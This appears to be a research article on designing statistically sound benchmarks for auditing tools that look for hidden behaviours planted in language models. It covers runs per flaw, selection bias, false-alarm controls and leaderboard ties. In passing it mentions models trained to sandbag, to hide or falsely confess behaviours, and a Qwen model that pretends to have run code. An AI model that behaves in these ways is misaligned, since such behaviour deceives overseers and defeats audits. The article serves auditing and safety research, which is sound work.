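It makes sense to do more runs per flaw when adding a flaw uses a lot of the budget. The number of runs should fall as the number of tools grows, because each extra run on a flaw has to be done once for each of the T tools.

The table applies this to the running example, with s² = 0.045, e² = 0.20 and 13 tools. It uses invented prices of 2 dollars per run and 30, 300 or 1,500 dollars per flaw. Each cell gives the approximate total cost of having an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap between two tools.

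| Runs per flaw | Flaws needed | Flaw costs $30 | Flaw costs $300 | Flaw costs $1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 385 | $22,000 | $126,000 | $588,000 |
| 2 | 228 | $19,000 | $80,000 | $354,000 |
| 4 | 149 | $20,000 | $60,000 | $239,000 |
| 7 | 116 | $25,000 | $56,000 | $195,000 |
| 16 | 91 | $41,000 | $65,000 | $174,000 |

The best number of runs is about 2 if a flaw costs 30 dollars and about 7 if it costs 300. AuditBench uses 16 runs, which is best only when a flaw costs about 1,500 dollars, the price of 750 runs. But the total cost changes slowly near the optimum. At 300 dollars a flaw, using four runs instead of seven raises it by only about 8%, while using a single run more than doubles it.

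The best numbers depend as much on the assumed variances as on the prices. If e² were 0.05, as in the coding-agent experiment with eight runs per task, the best numbers would fall to about 4 and 1. Even then, some flaws would need a second run to measure e².

Zhou and colleagues derived the same kind of formula for measuring one system's score. Theirs uses the variance between problems instead of s², because the difficulty of the problems doesn't cancel out of a single score. About 80% of their problems had the same result in all five runs, so even unlimited repeats would narrow the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%.

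Flaws don't all need the same number of runs. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) repeat only some tasks and use the disagreements between runs to limit the possible error. On a coding benchmark, their confidence intervals were typically 31% narrower than those from uniform random sampling with the same budget.

### When to add a training method

Adding flaws does not remove the bias that comes from planting them all in the same way. Suppose the tool-by-training-method variance is 0.005, as in the earlier reliability calculations, and a benchmark uses seven runs per flaw to look for a 20-point gap. If the claim is only about the training methods in the benchmark, 29 flaws are enough. Extending the claim to other, similar methods would take 39 flaws spread over eight methods, 57 over four, or about 1,440 over two. With one method, no number of flaws would be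 enough. For a 10-point gap, this broader claim would require at least eight methods.

These figures are optimistic because they treat the variance between training methods as known. Four methods give a poor estimate of it, and a t-test based on four methods would require a gap of 3.18 standard errors instead of 1.96.

A small benchmark may still be better off adding flaws than adding a training method. If its makers plan 56 flaws over four training methods, spreading them over a fifth would improve precision about as much as adding 13 flaws. At 300 dollars a flaw and 2 dollars a run, the 13 flaws would cost about 6,300 dollars, so the fifth method would be the better purchase only if it cost less than that to develop and differed substantially from the other four.

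### Choosing flaws without favouring a tool

Flaws that every tool or no tool finds cost money to test but don't help rank the tools. Harder items can make a ranking more efficient. *Searching the Internet for Challenging Benchmarks at Scale* (2025) found that a set of difficult texts ranked models better than a random set did. Benchmark makers who only want a ranking can therefore use the pilot to drop flaws that all or none of the tools find. A company that wants to know what share of flaws a tool would catch needs the easy ones too.

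Benchmark makers should check a flaw that every tool misses before dropping it, as *ARCH-B* (2026), a test for models that read images, did with 147 questions that all four of its trial models failed. If the flaw passes the check, there is a case for keeping it in a reserve set. A future tool might find exactly the flaws that current tools miss, and it would get no credit if those flaws had been dropped.

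Choosing flaws by one tool's results is much more dangerous. Suppose two tools each find half of all flaws, the flaws are equally difficult, and the benchmark's makers keep only those that the first tool missed in one pilot run. With the running example's interaction variance, the first tool would succeed in about 41% of new runs on the remaining flaws, and the second in 50%. This 9-point gap comes entirely from the selection, and a larger benchmark built the same way would only make it look more certain.

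Language tests have had this problem. Part of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was filtered to remove questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports that models from the GPT-3 family do significantly better on the unfiltered part.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studied such filters with 18 models and four datasets. Filtering hurt a model most when the filter used the same underlying model, and the choice of filter also changed the order of the other models. On one dataset, most models originally scored 80% to 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, they all scored between about 35% and 45%, so a few answers could change a model's rank. The filter also kept an unusually large share of questions on which human annotators disagreed.

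Benchmark makers can avoid most of this bias by screening flaws with older tools that are not in the ranking, or by setting difficulty through the design, as *Pando* does with the depth of its rules. If they have to screen with the competing tools, they should apply one rule to the results of all of them and run the tools again for the final scores.

### Keeping tuning flaws apart

Tuning a tool on the test flaws biases results the opposite way, in the tool's favour. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 AuditBench models, two from each of six behaviours. Those six behaviours account for 24 of the 56 target models, and the published averages include all 24.

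The bias may be small, because the researchers tuned settings such as steering strength against quick tests of the tools' output, not against the agent's final success rate. Readers could check by comparing the tools on only the eight behaviours not used in tuning. But this would leave 32 models, and with the running example's variances, the standard error of a gap would rise from 4.5–8.3 points to 6–11 points.

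*Pando* tested a tool on held-out models after an AI agent had improved it using only car-buying models that had learned no explanation. The tool beat relevance patching by 2.0 points on the car-buying models, by 1.4 points in the other two scenarios, and by 0.8 points on models with false explanations. The differences between these leads are well within the margin of error, but a tool that had partly adapted to the models used to develop it would produce the same pattern.

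The held-out set should include behaviours that the tools were not tuned on, because a tool tuned on a model that flatters users has an advantage on any other model that flatters users, whatever its training method.

### Models without a planted flaw

AuditBench can't measure false alarms, because all of its target models have a planted flaw. To measure them, a benchmark needs models without a planted flaw, and the agent must be able to report that it found nothing.

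Kane and colleagues show how misleading results can be without such controls. They trained five pairs of models, with a hidden behaviour in only one model of each pair, and tried ten attacks meant to bring it out. Some attacks produced replies that looked like evidence of the behaviour, but about equally often in both models. Someone who had tested only the flawed models might have counted those replies as successes.

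The rate of false alarms can also depend on the behaviour. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, trained "student" models on the answers of AuditBench models, hoping that the students would admit the hidden behaviour more readily. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a teacher that had no planted behaviour. When asked directly, this control student falsely confessed to each of 12 of the 14 behaviours at most 1.5% of the time. For self-promotion and for wanting users to become attached, the rate reached 16.5%. Reports of these two behaviours therefore need stronger evidence.

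The controls should be trained similarly to the flawed models. Otherwise a tool could succeed just by detecting that a model had been altered. In the sandbagging game, the red team could give its harmless models distracting habits as long as their test scores fell by no more than five points, which made the controls a demanding test of the blue team's methods.

If a tool raises no false alarm on 14 independent models without a flaw, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 19% (the one-sided 95% upper bound). A tool with that rate would raise no false alarm on 14 such models about 5% of the time (0.81¹⁴). Lowering that bound to 10% takes 29 models without a flaw, and lowering it to 5% takes 59, again with no false alarms.

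The ranking can depend on how many false alarms are acceptable. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) tested an agent that looks for harmful training jobs. With no false alarms allowed, a version with three tools caught 45.3% of the attacks and a version with five caught 6.2%. When 1% of harmless jobs could raise an alarm, the five-tool version caught 56.2% and the three-tool version 47.7%. The rates at zero false alarms are fragile because a single suspicious-looking harmless job can determine the threshold. Benchmark makers should therefore fix an acceptable false-alarm rate before they compare detection rates, and have enough clean models to measure it.

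### What a small set can do

A benchmark with only 14 flaws can still detect large gaps. In the running example, 16 runs on each flaw give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 25 points. Prasanna and colleagues had 14 pairs of teacher and student models, and asked each model 50 questions four times. With the most direct prompt, the teachers confessed in 22% of replies on average and the students in 65%. The difference was statistically significant with all three prompts they tried. They used each student's best result during training, which favours the students, but their conclusion held when they checked other ways of choosing the result.

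A small set can also rule out weak tools, whose exact rank doesn't matter. If a tool finds none of 14 independent flaws, its true success rate is probably below 19%, by the same calculation as for false alarms.

Close study of a single flaw can explain why a tool works. One AuditBench model becomes more enthusiastic over the course of a conversation. Prasanna and colleagues trained students only on that model's single replies, which cannot show this escalation, yet the students described it in over 80% of their answers to the most direct prompt. This is good evidence that a student can acquire knowledge of a behaviour from training data that doesn't visibly demonstrate it, and the evidence would be equally strong if the benchmark had no other flaws.

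### Groups of tied tools

Small benchmarks exaggerate the winner's score, because the top tool usually wins partly by luck. Under the running example's assumptions, if thirteen equally good tools each made 16 runs on 14 flaws, the winner would score about 11 points above its true average.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this effect on public leaderboards. SWE-bench Verified had results for 173 systems on 500 software tasks. The two leaders tied at 79.2%, and the researchers estimate that luck contributed about 0.9 points to that score. They also checked 14 benchmarks by picking each leader using half the tasks and scoring it on the other half. The leaders' original scores were off by 2.4 points on average, and the researchers' correction reduced this error to 0.7 points.

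They recommend publishing groups along with the ranks. Their method starts with the top system's rank interval and adds the next system as long as all the intervals in the group share at least one rank. This puts 13 systems in the leading group on SWE-bench Verified. With AuditBench's published averages and the running example's variances, the three scaffolded tools would tie for first place. Members of a group may not be equally good, but the benchmark can't separate them, so a company could reasonably pick the cheapest.

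### Releasing the results for each item

With only averages, other researchers can't check the groups, estimate the variances or find flaws that make faulty test cases. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, a position paper from April 2026, argues that benchmark results should normally include every item, the test conditions, the model's response and the score, mainly because many defects can't be seen in averages. One of its examples is a reasoning test with questions such as which animal Emily the wolf is afraid of. The questions fell into groups by answer, such as "sheep" or "wolf", so the scores partly reflected which animals a model tends to name, not just how well it deduces.

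One objection to publishing flaws is that developers can tune tools on them and investigator agents can learn the list from their training data. Prasanna and colleagues already chose an auditor whose training data ended before AuditBench appeared. The position paper argues that openness also makes leaks easier to detect, and that the extra work is small because the responses already exist. It suggests holding out some items, limiting access to verified researchers, or delaying publication.

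For auditing benchmarks, a partial release would avoid most of the risk. A table with one row per flaw, one column per tool and the number of successes in each cell is enough to calculate the standard errors and groups. The rows need labels for the training method and for which models share a behaviour, but they don't need to name the behaviour. For AuditBench, the table would contain 728 numbers. Transcripts are more sensitive but also more useful for finding mistakes, and they helped Sheshadri and colleagues discover the invented user messages. Benchmark makers could publish transcripts for flaws they are about to retire and share the rest only with verified researchers.

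### A few realistic flaws or many artificial ones

Researchers disagree about whether to spend a limited budget on making test cases realistic and varied or on making more of them. Wang and colleagues want target models that behave like ordinary models apart from the flaw. They built models with three biases that a medical AI could plausibly pick up, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women. For each bias, they checked that the model showed it when the patient's description should trigger it and not otherwise, and that the model had kept its general abilities and style. Finding these biases is close to what an auditor would have to do in practice, but three flaws are too few for any ranking of tools to reach significance in a sign test.

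*Pando* instead uses hundreds of artificial rules. Each rule has an exact right answer, so researchers can also check directly whether a tool's output contains information about the rule, which is much harder for a vague trait such as flattery.

The dispute depends largely on how much a tool's success varies between kinds of flaw, compared with how much it varies between flaws of one kind. Suppose each tool makes 224 runs, either one on each of 224 flaws of a single kind or 16 on each of 14 flaws of different kinds. If the kind of flaw accounts for half of the running example's interaction variance, then for a claim about flaws in general, the gap between two tools has a standard error of about 22 points in the first design and 9 in the second. The first design is better for such a claim only if the kind of flaw accounts for less than about 7% of that variance. For a claim about the single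 kind it tests, the first design has a standard error of 4.5 points.

A variety of flaws therefore seems better for a general ranking, while a large artificial set is better for improving a tool or showing that it fails at a basic task. A benchmark could combine the two by generating several variants of each of many kinds of flaw. Its makers could include a few variants of each kind in the pilot to measure how much the results depend on the kind of flaw.

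Neither approach guarantees that the ranking holds for flaws nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls this transfer unclear and instead tests tools on models' ordinary behaviour, by changing an input to see whether the answer changes. Some natural flaws could also serve as test cases. Kane and colleagues used Google's Gemma 3, which expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and a Qwen model that sometimes pretends to have run code. Other researchers had already documented both behaviours, so an auditor's report could be checked against known answers. There are too few such cases to rank tools, but a tool that led on planted flaws and missed most of the natural ones would be a good reason to distrust the ranking.
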